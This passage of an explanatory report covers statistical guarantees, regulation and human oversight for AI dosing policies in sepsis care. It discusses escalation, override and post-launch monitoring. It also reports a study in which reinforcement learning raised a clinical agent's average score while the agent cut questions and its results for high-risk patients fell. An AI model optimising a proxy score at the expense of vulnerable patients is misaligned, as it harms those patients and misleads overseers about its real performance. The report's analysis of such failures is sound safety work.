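How often clinicians break a rule is a useful guide to whether it should be a ban. They gave excess vasopressor in only 2.5% of the relevant cases, and some of the known exceptions are diagnoses, such as brain injury, that the program could look up, so a rule against excess vasopressor would make a reasonable ban with listed exceptions. Clinicians went against the low-pressure rule in 53.7% of cases, so until someone establishes why, it is better suited to an alert prompting a doctor to look again.

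Bans can also conflict. Festor and colleagues mention giving fluid boluses to patients with heart failure as another hazard. If a developer banned all fluid for these patients, and one of them had low arterial and venous pressures, the missing-fluid rule would require fluid and the new rule would forbid it, so no action would be permitted.

### What is hard to express in a formula

Some thresholds have no agreed value. Festor and colleagues say there is no clear cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so they repeated their comparison over a range of values. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes high blood pressure from 95 mmHg in its sepsis patients but from 85 mmHg in a separate cohort. Part of the difference may reflect the patients' conditions. The benchmark also adds the penalties for several harms together, so a mean pressure of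 95 mmHg counts as much as a lactate of 4 mmol/L. A policy can then offset one against the other at a rate that most clinicians reading the thresholds would not notice.

Many formulas limit a proxy because nobody can measure the harm directly. The two fluid scenarios use central venous pressure to judge how full a patient's circulation is, and Festor and colleagues call it a poor proxy, though the closest one in their data. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) limits lactate in simulated sepsis treatment, where the limit improved both reward and safety. This is encouraging, but the simulator determines how lactate relates to recovery. In real patients, lactate can also rise for other reasons, such as liver failure, and lowering it does not necessarily prevent the harm.

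Patients' goals are even harder to include. For someone who has chosen comfort over further intensive treatment, leaving low blood pressure untreated may be the right decision. A developer can add a field for treatment goals, but patients change their minds, and the record may not show the change in time. Death and disability also need different weights for a patient who accepts a higher risk of death to avoid lasting disability than for one who wants to survive regardless of disability.

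*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) is a recent example of how much such weights matter. In it, a language model asks about a simulated patient's findings and then chooses an action. The model's score is the value of that action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 for each question. Murphy and Saenz set these values by hand and state that clinical experts have not validated them.

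In a task about chest and abdominal pain, reinforcement learning on this score raised the average from 0.251 to 0.285, while the average for high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098. Only two of the 60 test patients were high-risk, so the fall is an illustration, not a reliable estimate. It also means their losses barely affect the overall average, and would have to be weighted about 17 times as heavily to cancel the other patients' gains.

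The same pattern appeared in a single training run on a medication-refill task with 60 patients, seven of them high-risk. Further training raised the average score from 0.318 to 0.431 but lowered the high-risk score from 0.195 to 0.032, as the model cut its questions from 2.8 to 1.3 per patient. Whether the model improved is a clinical judgement about how much a missed emergency matters compared with a few extra questions. Murphy and Saenz are right to report high-risk patients separately, and a developer could also set a separate limit for that group.

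The most difficult omissions are hazards that nobody listed. Jia and colleagues found sudden dose changes in a third of patients under their original policy. Festor and colleagues' four scenarios don't include such changes, even though two researchers worked on both studies. A policy could obey all four rules and still switch a patient repeatedly between no vasopressor and the maximum dose, as long as the pressure stayed between 55 and 95. Systematic prompts make such omissions less likely, but they can't guarantee that a list is complete. AMLAS therefore requires developers to keep a log of erroneous behaviour when they integrate the component into the wider system. Imrie and colleagues point out that the log for a treatment policy has to record sequences of decisions, because each dose in a dangerous series may look acceptable by itself.

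## What do regulators and industry safety standards require?

Regulators ask a manufacturer to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they accept test results, engineering records, clinical data and plans for human supervision as evidence. They rarely ask for the kind of proof described so far. The details differ between medicine, aviation and road transport.

| | Medicine | Aviation | Road vehicles |
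|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | The manufacturer sets the criteria and weighs risk against benefit | The regulator sets a maximum failure rate for each level of severity | The manufacturer sets most criteria, often by comparison with human drivers |
| Evidence | Risk analysis, testing and, for riskier devices, clinical data | Failure analysis for hardware, a strict development process for software | Hazard analysis, simulation and road testing |
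| Later changes | New review, unless the regulator approved a plan for the change | Approval of the changed design | In the US, mostly the manufacturer's own assessment |
| People | Clinicians can review and override | Pilots stay in command | A driver supervises, unless the car is driverless |

### Which rules cover a dosing policy?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but a 2016 law exempts some decision-support programs. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, sets out four criteria that a program must meet to be exempt:

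1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as continuous monitors.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

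A sepsis dosing policy would almost certainly fail the fourth criterion. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet it, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. By contrast, a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can be exempt. A program that calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a diabetic patient, much like the one in Thomas and colleagues' experiment, is a device, because its user is a patient and the decision is urgent.

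Critics of the 2022 version argued that some of its conditions had no basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under the current version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that gives only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program otherwise meets the criteria. A sepsis policy still fails the criteria because sepsis decisions are urgent.

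In the European Union, the AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Software that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it, as the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains. EU device law requires such an assessment for software whose advice could cause death or serious harm, so a sepsis policy would qualify. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage.

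The medical duties may still change. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where manufacturers can skip AI Act requirements because device law already gives equal protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The high-risk duties do not apply directly to aircraft and cars, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes the rules for those sectors.

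### How much risk is acceptable?

Medical device manufacturers around the world follow ISO 14971, a risk management standard that defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer lists hazards, estimates the risk from each, reduces it where necessary, and keeps checking after the product is on sale. The standard also ranks ways to reduce risk. For a sepsis policy, the manufacturer should first consider a safer design, such as removing an extreme dose from the list of actions. Protective measures, such as a limit in the pump, come next, and warnings and training come last.

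ISO 14971 contains no number that could serve as the risk tolerance α. Manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and if a risk exceeds them and cannot practicably be reduced, they may still argue that the benefits outweigh it. The AI Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but also gives no figure. This flexibility makes sense in medicine, since a 5% risk of serious harm may be reasonable in a treatment for septic shock but not in one for wrinkles. It also means that a certificate for α = 5% cannot show by itself that 5% is acceptable.

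Aviation regulators do set numbers. For large aeroplanes, US and European guidance ties the permitted failure rate to the consequences:

| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injury to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, normally with many deaths and the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

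Regulators derived the last figure from historical accident rates. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, much as an analyst divides δ among several tests. They also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

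Car manufacturers use two standards for different causes of harm. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in situations where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily people could avoid it. Together, these ratings determine a level from A to D. Sudden loss of braking on a motorway would be level D, for which the standard's usual target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

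ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, for example when a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The manufacturer has to set an acceptance criterion and then search for situations in which the design is inadequate, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The standard sets no universal limit, but EU rules for approving automated driving systems suggest a guide of at most one death per 10 million hours of operation.

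The same distinction applies in intensive care, where a jammed pump has malfunctioned but a policy that recommends a harmful dose may be working as its developers designed it. Reliable hardware does not prevent harmful recommendations.

### How much can testing prove?

Suppose a system has the same unknown probability p of failing in each of n independent trials. The probability of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

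(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the *rule of three*:

p ≈ 3/n.

This is why no failures in 200 simulated insulin trials could not rule out a true failure rate of about 1.5%. The same formula works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a system would have to run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without failing. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take 82 years to log those hours. Engineers would also have to leave the system unchanged during that time, because strictly speaking the record applies only to the version they tested.

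Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument for software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered the common remedy of having separate teams write several versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote. If the versions fail independently, the calculated failure rate is tiny. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and proving independence to the necessary precision would take as much testing as before.

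Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If nothing is known about a system except that it has run for t hours without failing, and every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that it survives another s hours is

t / (t + s).

After 10,000 failure-free hours, the chance of completing another 10,000 is therefore only 50%. Someone with good reasons to trust the design could start from a more favourable assumption, but most of their confidence would then come from those reasons, not the test.

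For driving, the best-known calculation is *Driving to Safety* (2016) by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

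Suppose a driverless fleet had covered 270 million miles, about the smaller of these distances, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Injury crashes are common enough for this to be strong statistical evidence. If humans would have had 1,000 crashes and the fleet had 180, the reduction would be between roughly 79% and 85% after allowing for chance variation in the fleet's count. It would be less certain whether the human drivers were comparable, especially if the company made that comparison itself.

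The same fleet's evidence on deaths would be much weaker. With no deaths, 270 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.11 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human figure that Kalra and Paddock used. One death would raise the bound to about 1.8, and two would raise it to 2.3, so the result depends on whether the analyst counts deaths that the car did not cause. For example, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo driverless taxi, and one person died. The human figure also covers all American roads, while a driverless taxi fleet may drive mostly in cities.

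A good average can also hide a specific weakness. If the cars sometimes drove into closed construction zones but had not yet hurt anyone, the injury rate would not reflect the problem.

Hospitals would need far fewer trials because their targets are less extreme. To show that a policy causes a certain injury in fewer than one stay in 1,000, a hospital needs about 3,000 stays without that injury. Recognising failures is harder. The loss of an aircraft is obvious, but many patients with sepsis die even under good treatment, so a death caused by a bad dose may look like any other. If mortality is 20% under normal care and a policy raises it to 21%, a randomised trial would need about 25,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

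### What evidence do regulators accept instead?

Aviation regulators do not require developers to measure software failure rates as low as one in a billion hours, because nobody can. The main software standard they recognise, DO-178C, sets no failure rate but requires a stricter development process as the possible consequences get worse. Software that could cause a catastrophe must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them. Engineers trace each requirement to the code and the tests, and show that the tests thoroughly exercised the program's logic.

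This works badly for a neural network. Its code mostly multiplies inputs by learned numbers, so a single test can run nearly every line and reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore developed *learning assurance*. Under its March 2024 guidance, developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and keep the test data separate from the training data. They then verify the trained model, both before and after it is installed on the aircraft's computer. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

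The 2024 guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later. So even aviation, with its precise targets, has had no settled way to approve the kind of policy this report describes.

The FDA's standard is a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The evidence a manufacturer needs depends on the route to market. It can show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (the 510(k) route), ask the FDA to classify a new type of device with low or moderate risk (De Novo), or seek full approval for a high-risk device, usually with clinical trials. A certificate with a stated δ could support any of these applications, but none requires one.

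Some of the FDA's guidance on AI is unfinished. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency aims to finalise its guidance on marketing submissions and lifecycle management for AI devices within a year. It also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, which would matter for treatment policies built on language models. The agency has already published a discussion paper on generative AI, which organises risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error's consequences would be, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

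### What happens when the policy changes?

A learned policy is easy to retrain, and each new version could be worse than the last. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer submit a plan that describes intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Some changes still require a new application, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which ones do (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

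Formal guarantees would fit well into such a plan. The plan could specify the test that each retrained version must pass on fresh data, and divide δ among the planned versions so that the chance of ever releasing one that breaks the constraint is at most 5%. The FDA could then review one procedure instead of every new policy. The 5% bound would still depend on the same assumptions about the data, so the plan should also state when the manufacturer must stop updating.

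The AI Act has a similar provision. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Systems already on the market before the high-risk duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a manufacturer can keep an old policy exempt by not improving it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

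Aviation authorities must approve changes to a certified design, with a simpler procedure for minor ones. EASA wrote its guidance for models that stop learning before approval. In the United States, car manufacturers have much more freedom, because they certify their own vehicles against federal standards and can send new driving software to cars without federal approval. Some states, such as California, do require permits for driverless operation.

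### What must people still do?

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's current text on human oversight. The provider has to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
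- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*.

The last item on the list is difficult in intensive care. A robot arm can stop, but a patient's blood pressure may collapse if a vasopressor stops suddenly. For a system that controls a pump, the safe fallback is more likely to be to keep the current dose and urgently call a nurse, and even that is safe only for a short time.

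Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but it does not specify how often they must succeed. This matters because, according to the FDA guidance, automation bias can lead a clinician to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because no alert appeared, and the bias gets worse when time is short. A dosing system for septic shock therefore relies on human checks under the time pressure that makes them least reliable.

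Under ISO 26262, a hazard counts as simple to control only if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, and as normally controllable if at least 90% could. Below 90%, the manufacturer can't count the driver's help as reducing the risk. If hospitals used a similar rule, they could count on a clinician's override only after measuring how often clinicians notice a harmful recommendation and correct it in time.

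In aviation, EASA distinguishes between systems that assist a person, those that work in a team with one, and those that act largely on their own. Its 2024 guidance covers only the first two. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, deals with vehicles that have no human supervisor, so the manufacturer must show that the vehicle can handle the problems a driver otherwise would.

### Where does a certificate fit in a safety case?

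UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence behind each claim, but sets no pass mark for driving performance. AMLAS produces the same kind of argument for a machine-learning component. England's health service has a similar requirement for health software under the DCB0129 standard.

The author of a safety case starts with a main claim, such as "This dosing adviser is acceptably safe for adults with septic shock in our intensive-care unit". They divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For the sepsis example, part of the result might look like this:

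| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The list of hazards is adequate | Structured review by clinicians and engineers, past incidents |
| Untreated low pressure averages at most 0.05 time steps per stay | Statistical certificate with δ = 5% |
| The certificate's assumptions hold in this unit | Counts of supporting records, review of unrecorded reasons for treatment, comparison of local patients with the data |
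| The measured number represents the hazard | Clinicians' review of individual cases |
| Forbidden doses never reach the pump | Software verification |
| Staff correct harmful recommendations in time | Tests with the staff who will use the system |
| The hospital will notice if performance gets worse | Monitoring plan with limits for switching the system off |

The certificate directly supports only the second claim, and its value depends on the two claims below it. If δ is 5% and reviewers think there is a 20% chance that hidden confounding has made the certificate invalid, the total doubt could be as high as 25%. This total is only a rough guide, since δ is an error rate over repeated datasets and the 20% is a judgement. Reducing δ to 1% would take about 54% more data with Hoeffding's inequality and would lower the total only to 21%. Better records of why doctors chose each dose could reduce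 the doubt much more.

A safety case can also make people overconfident, because the people who write it usually set out to show that the system is safe. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the accident, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. UL 4600 is meant to counter this tendency with an independent assessment, measurements in service that can show when a claim was wrong, and long lists of hazards and pitfalls that the manufacturer must address.

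## How can a formal guarantee be combined with expert oversight?

When clinicians supervise a learned policy, patients are affected by what the two decide together. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are unsafe. The system escalates 200 of the 1,000 to an expert, including 40 of the unsafe ones, and acts on the other 800 by itself. Experts catch 80% of the unsafe recommendations they see (an invented figure), so they stop 32 and miss eight. The ten that the system never escalated also get through, which makes 18 in total, or 1.8% of all recommendations. In general,

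unsafe recommendations that get through = U × (1 − e × k),

where U is the number of unsafe recommendations, e is the share of them that the system escalates, and k is the share of those that experts catch. Here that is 50 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 18.

| Change | Unsafe | Never escalated | Missed by experts | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| The policy makes half as many unsafe recommendations | 25 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
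| The system escalates 45 of the 50 | 50 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Experts catch 95% | 50 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| The system escalates all 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, but busier experts catch only 60% | 50 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Escalating everything gives the experts five times as many cases. If their catch rate falls below 64% as a result, more unsafe recommendations get through than before. The formula also leaves out harm the experts cause. If they replace 5% of the 160 safe recommendations they review with something unsafe, eight more patients are affected and the total rises to 26.

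### Refusal

The simplest design is for the algorithm to certify nothing when the evidence is too weak, as Seldonian algorithms do when they return "No Solution Found", and for clinicians to continue their current practice. This design acts on U because the guarantee limits the probability of releasing a policy that breaks its constraint. It doesn't depend on how well experts review advice, but it assumes that their current practice is acceptable and that they can still carry it out.

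Testing a policy alone can rule out a system that would have helped. Suppose clinicians working alone make 30 unsafe decisions in every 1,000. A policy that makes 50 on its own fails a requirement to do no worse than the clinicians, even if the policy and clinicians together let through only 18.

A refusal is also ambiguous, because the policy may be harmful or there may be too little data to certify it. In the earlier vasopressor example, the new policy was estimated to be safer than the clinicians, but 1,000 patients were too few to certify it. A refusal alone would give a hospital no reason to run a trial, but the hospital might reasonably run one if it also saw the estimate.

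### Set-valued policies

A policy that recommends a single dose doesn't show whether other doses have nearly the same expected result. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) presents policies that return a set of actions with nearly equal expected results. The clinician chooses among them based on factors the reward leaves out, such as side effects or the patient's wishes.

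They define the value of such a policy by the worst choices it permits:

V^π(s) = the lowest Q^π(s, a) among the actions a in the set π(s).

Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the clinician takes action a now and the worst permitted action at every later step. The policy is near-optimal with margin ζ if V^π(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s) in every state, where V* is the best achievable value.

Tang and colleagues' algorithm includes an action in the clinician's set of options only if the value stays within a chosen margin of the best, such as 5%, even when all later choices are the worst ones permitted. Checking each action only under optimal later treatment would let small losses compound. A clinician who chose an action 5% below the best at each of 18 steps, with a reward only at the end, could reduce the value to 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, of the best.

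This guarantee holds whichever action in the set the expert chooses. However, the theorem assumes that rewards are never negative and that no state can recur. In the sepsis experiment, death scored −100 and patients could return to earlier states, so the theorem doesn't apply. V* was also estimated from clinical records, which are subject to confounding.

The experiment used 20,940 patients from MIMIC-III. With a 5% margin, the set-valued policy offered more than one action in half of the states. It scored about 3% and 8% below the best single-action policy on two off-policy estimates. But these estimates spread the probability over the actions in each set, so they don't test the worst choices, which are what the definition is about.

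Sicker patients had fewer options. Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment matters more for these patients, but part of the pattern may come from defining the margin as a percentage of the value. If survival scores +100 and death −100, a 5% margin allows a loss of about 2.3 percentage points of survival at a value of 90 (95% survival), but only 0.5 points at a value of 20 (60% survival).

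In some states, the algorithm treated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues think these patients may have been so ill that neither choice made much difference, but confounding by severity could produce the same result. A set of near-equivalent actions can therefore include an unsafe one. Offering the clinician a set reduces U only if the clinician chooses more safely than the policy would.

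### Calibrated escalation

Escalation rules work on e, the share of unsafe recommendations that reach an expert. A rule such as "ask when confidence is below 80%" has no known error rate, because a model's stated confidence is often wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed this with conformal prediction, a close relative of conformal risk control. Their system, KnowNo, uses a language model to plan a robot's actions. They calibrated it on 400 situations, but the arithmetic is simpler with 99:

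1. Someone records the correct next step in each of the 99 situations.
2. The language model lists four possible steps, plus "an option not listed here", and assigns a confidence to each. The situation's score is 1 minus the confidence in the correct option.
3. For a tolerance of 15%, the program takes the 85th smallest score. If that is 0.7, the program will keep every option with a confidence of at least 0.3.
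4. In a new situation, the robot acts if exactly one option remains. Otherwise it asks a person.

As with conformal risk control, if the situations are exchangeable, the remaining options are guaranteed to include the correct one at least 85% of the time. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score the whole sequence by the lowest confidence in any correct step, so one threshold covers the entire task.

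Guaranteeing that the robot completes its task requires further assumptions: the person always picks the correct option if it is on the list and stops the robot if it isn't, and the robot can carry out a correct plan. In a kitchen test with a 15% error tolerance, the robot had a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. When it could not ask for help, it had a correct plan in 62%. It asked for help in 67% of trials, and at least once in 92% of trials of a sorting task with several steps, which is more often than intensive-care staff could realistically answer.

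Later work has tried to reduce the number of requests. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner so that fewer options remain after the threshold, and keeps the same assumption about the person. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) separates two reasons for doubt. If several outcomes could fit an instruction, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls and later learns from the correction. On three tasks, people intervened in about 5% to 6% of steps, compared with 6% to 20% when a person watched and decided when to step in. These figures count each question as a single step, however long it takes to answer.

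When a system learns from the expert's answers, its old calibration no longer applies, because its model changes and the cases it asked about are not typical of future ones. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by weighting past cases according to how likely the system was to ask about them, and by recalculating the threshold as the model improves. Its theorem limits the probability that the final human-AI decision is wrong at any given time step. On videos of workplace hazards, with a tolerance of 5%, the system consulted the expert on 21.7% of cases, compared with 57.1% for a method that did not learn.

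This theorem covers the joint decision only if the human is always right. In the experiments, the "human" was the benchmark's answer key. In the example of the 1,000 recommendations, this means assuming that the number missed by experts is zero instead of eight. If real reviewers answered 20% of their questions incorrectly, they could add 4.3 percentage points of error to the permitted 5%.

The guarantees also hold on average across situations, not in each one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about KnowNo, and Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, report that applied papers sometimes misread such guarantees as applying to individual cases. If one patient in ten is unusual, a system could reach 95% overall by including the right treatment for every ordinary patient but only half of the unusual ones. The expert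 would then get a list without the right treatment for many of the patients for whom a correct list matters most. Hullman and colleagues add that a set does not show which of its options is more credible. Two doctors can therefore use the same set differently, and the guarantee doesn't determine how good either decision will be.

### Rules tested on held-out cases

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, include the expert's performance explicitly. They tested AI agents that audit the records of past patients, for example to determine whether someone developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives an answer and states its confidence. If the confidence is at least τ, the system accepts the answer, and otherwise a clinician reviews it. The reliability of the combination is

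R(τ) = c × a + (1 − c) × a_h,

where c is the share of answers the system accepts, a is the share of those that are correct, and a_h is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly. In the dosing example, c is 0.8, a is 790/800 and a_h is 192/200, so R is 98.2%. Note that a_h is 96% although experts catch only 80% of unsafe recommendations, because most of the cases they review were safe to begin with.

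The aim is to find the threshold with the lowest cost that still meets a target for R. If every review costs the same, this means the threshold that requires the fewest reviews. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run each agent once on all 750 cases. The review happens after the agent has answered, so the saved answers can be used to test every threshold.
2. On 375 of the cases, choose the cheapest threshold whose estimated reliability exceeds the target by at least five percentage points.
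3. Fix that threshold and apply it to the other 375 cases.
4. Compute a 95% lower limit on R. The system qualifies only if this limit reaches the target.

The five-point margin is needed because a threshold can look good on the first half by luck. Across a range of targets, 95% of the chosen rules qualified with the margin and only 46% without it. A rule that fails the test does not qualify, and it may not be adjusted and retested on the same cases.

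The table shows five of the 16 systems at a target of 76%. The last column gives the lowest a_h at which each system would still qualify.

| System | Correct without review | Cases reviewed | Estimated R | Lower limit | Lowest a_h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
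| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Fifteen systems qualified, but Gemini-3.1-Pro did so only with a clinician reviewing every case. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but Sonnet 5 needed fewer reviews because its confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. GLM-5.2 sent so few cases to review that it would have failed even with perfect reviewers.

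In this experiment, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a_h was 90% rather than having clinicians review the escalated cases, so every result depends on that figure. The last column of the table is therefore the most useful one for a hospital, because it shows how accurate reviewers must be on escalated cases, which are likely to be harder than average. Under the same assumption, reviewing every case gives 90% reliability, more than any of the mixed rules, so automation saved work but did not make the audits more accurate.

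A target of 76% also allows almost a quarter of the answers to be wrong, which may be tolerable in a first pass through old records but not in vasopressor dosing. In dosing, an expert's intervention also changes the patient's condition and therefore the later recommendations, so saved answers can't be used to compare thresholds. Chatrath and colleagues say each rule has to be run or simulated in full, and leave large-scale tests of this kind to future work.

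### Monitoring after launch

A system that qualified last year may be worse now, so a hospital will want to keep checking it. An ordinary test has a 5% false alarm rate only if the hospital tests the data once, with a sample size fixed in advance. If it tests the accumulated data after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Stephan Bongers of CWI, a Dutch research institute, points out that collecting more data because the first result was inconclusive also raises the chance of a false alarm.

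Some tests stay valid however often anyone looks. Suppose the hospital tolerates unsafe final decisions in 2% of cases, and reviewers judge a random sample of decisions one at a time. A running score starts at 1. Each unsafe decision multiplies it by 0.04/0.02 = 2, and each safe one multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1,

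and if the rate is lower, the average multiplier is below 1. By a standard result called Ville's inequality, the chance that such a score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. An alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, even if staff check the score after every decision.

The alarm responds quickly only to large changes. If the experts in the dosing example stopped catching anything, the rate would rise from 1.8% to 5%, and a new test would need roughly 200 judged decisions to raise the alarm. If their catch rate fell from 80% to 50%, the rate would rise to 3%, and the test would need roughly 4,000. The score also shrinks while things go well, which delays a later alarm. The hospital can avoid this by restarting the test every month, but it must then divide the 5% false-alarm probability among the restarts.

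Bongers applies the same idea to off-policy evaluation. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. While clinicians continue their current practice, a hospital could keep comparing it with a new policy and switch as soon as the evidence is sufficient. In a simulated grid game, ordinary intervals missed the true value at some point more often than allowed, while the confidence sequence did not. Bongers's version is asymptotic, so its guarantee is only approximate in small samples. Long treatments also still leave little overlap between the two policies.

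Monitoring limits how long the number can stay above 18, but it does not reduce the 18 itself. This works only if an alarm leads to a fallback that people trust. For sepsis, the fallback would usually be the clinicians' own practice, so they need to remain able to treat patients without the system. Reviewers also need to recognise unsafe decisions, because the score counts only the ones they identify.

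### From the policy to the joint decision

Suppose a hospital has a certificate that at most 5% of a policy's recommendations are unsafe, and its experts have a 20% miss rate. The certificate alone doesn't limit the share of final decisions that are unsafe, because clinicians may replace safe recommendations with worse ones. Multiplying the two rates to conclude that experts fail to catch unsafe recommendations in at most 1% of cases requires that they review every unsafe recommendation. The miss rate must also be measured on cases where the policy's recommendation is unsafe, rather than on ordinary cases, because the policy and the expert may make the same mistake, for instance when an important diagnosis is missing from the record.

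When treatment involves a series of decisions, following only some of a policy's recommendations can also be unsafe. A policy might recommend little fluid now because it will start a vasopressor in the next block. If the doctor accepts the first recommendation and rejects the second, the patient gets too little of both, although the policy's full plan and the doctor's full plan might each have been safe. A certificate for trajectories under the policy doesn't cover this mixture. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) similarly notes that risk control can certify the error rate among automated cases, but not how well people perform on the rest.

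A hospital has to measure the joint decisions of the system and its experts to bound how often they are unsafe. It could draw a random sample of all decisions, including those the system never escalated, and ask independent clinicians to judge both the recommendation and what the patient received, without telling them which was which. If 18 of 1,000 final decisions were unsafe, an exact binomial calculation would give a 95% upper limit of 2.7%. This limit requires no assumption about how often experts catch the system's errors, and it includes any harm the experts caused. The calculation assumes independent decisions, so the sample should contain only one per patient. The limit applies only to the staff, workload and software version at the time.

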